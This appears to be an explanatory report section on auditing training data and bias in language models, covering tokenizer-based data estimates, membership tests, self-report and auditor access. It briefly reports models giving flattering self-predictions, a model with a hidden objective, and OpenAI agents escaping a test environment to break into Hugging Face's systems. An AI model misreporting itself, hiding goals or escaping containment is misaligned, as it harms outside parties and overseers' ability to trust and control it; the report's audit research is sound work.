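In tests with known mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. It was about 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of English source, such as books and web pages, because these share most of their vocabulary. When applied to commercial tokenizers, the method estimated that the training data were 63 percent code for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 39 percent non-English text for GPT-4o's.

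#### When the tokenizer misleads

A developer can train a tokenizer and a model on different text. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the first Llama tokenizer was trained on 23 percent books and 11 percent web text, while Meta had reported 4.5 percent books and 82 percent web text for the model's pretraining. Developers also reuse existing tokenizers. The first OLMo model used one trained on the Pile, so an estimate based on it would describe the Pile instead of OLMo's own corpus.

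A newer method estimates the share of individual tokens. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, rely on the tendency of tokens created earlier to be more common, a relationship that looks similar in different corpora. Their average error was about 3 percent of a token's true share at best, and 6 to 24 percent for a corpus that mixed web text, Wikipedia, code and mathematics, depending on the known text they started from. They also estimated the mixture itself by adding up the estimates for the tokens in each category, with an error as low as about 3 percent.

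Even a perfect estimate would be of limited use for finding bias. An auditor could learn how common "engineer" is, but not how often "he" follows it. Each language's share of the data is more useful because it suggests where to look for political slant.

### Testing whether a text was in the data

A dataset-membership test checks whether a model was trained on a particular text. Models usually predict text from their training data better than similar text that wasn't in it, so most of these tests look for unusually high token probabilities. One simple version, Zlib, adjusts for how predictable the text is by measuring how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

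Early results were misleadingly good. One well-known benchmark compared Wikipedia text from before 2017, which the models had seen, with text from after 2023, which they had not. A test could score well by telling the two periods apart, even if it couldn't detect whether a text was in the training data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by matching seen and unseen text for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality, then ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models.

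The best tests for whether text was in the training data averaged 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Zlib test scored only 0.59 on pretraining text. Collections of mathematical problems were much easier to detect than other text. Deliberately using mismatched comparison texts changed scores by up to 0.42.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a developer used, say, an archive of state-controlled news. Combining results for thousands of articles would reduce random error but would not correct for a poor comparison set. Good comparison texts are hard to find because a developer that crawled the archive probably crawled similar articles too.

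*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers can also run membership tests on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) reports that the best evidence comes from rare tokens that appear in the dataset, not from the order of merges. Its improved test had more mixed results when false alarms had to be very rare. Developers could make some of this research harder by withholding the list of merges, since *Train It and Forget It* (2025) shows that a tokenizer can work without that list.

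Researchers can sometimes recover passages that a model has memorized. This proves that the passages were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much similar text the data contained.

### Why asking the model does not work

Training does not give a model a list of its sources. A chatbot asked what it was trained on can produce a plausible answer from articles about other chatbots, its developer's public statements, or examples in post-training.

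*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar problem when models predict their own behavior. Their predictions were mostly generic, which is consistent with the models having learned what AI assistants are like from text about them. They were also too flattering, since the models reported less harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic AI agent. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it missed most of the bias they had measured.

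GPT-4o's vocabulary was better evidence about its data than the model's own answers. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that over 40 percent of GPT-4o's longer Chinese tokens came from pornography or online gambling, which suggests that such text was common in the tokenizer's data. Yet GPT-4o often could not explain these tokens, and it repeated them correctly only 54 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for ordinary Chinese tokens.

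### What confidential access could add

An auditor can sometimes measure a model's bias without access to its internal activity. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and then simulated auditors estimating how differently each classifier treated two groups. More queries and computing power improved the estimates more than internal access did. Internal access was most useful for detecting whether a developer had tampered with the reported answers. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the results may not apply to language models. The auditors also measured only the size of a bias and did not look for its cause.

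Finding the cause of a bias requires different material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits needing greater assurance include access to the model's weights and internal activity, and permission to fine-tune it. It also lists internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. For tracing a bias, the most useful additions would be the base model, checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and the training data. An auditor could then run the same test on every checkpoint to find when the bias appeared, search the data used at that stage, and retrain a small model on an altered version of that data. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

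Recent practice falls well short of this. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Under those terms, an audit of bias could compare the base and aligned models only if OpenAI had agreed to that question beforehand, and the public might never see the answer.
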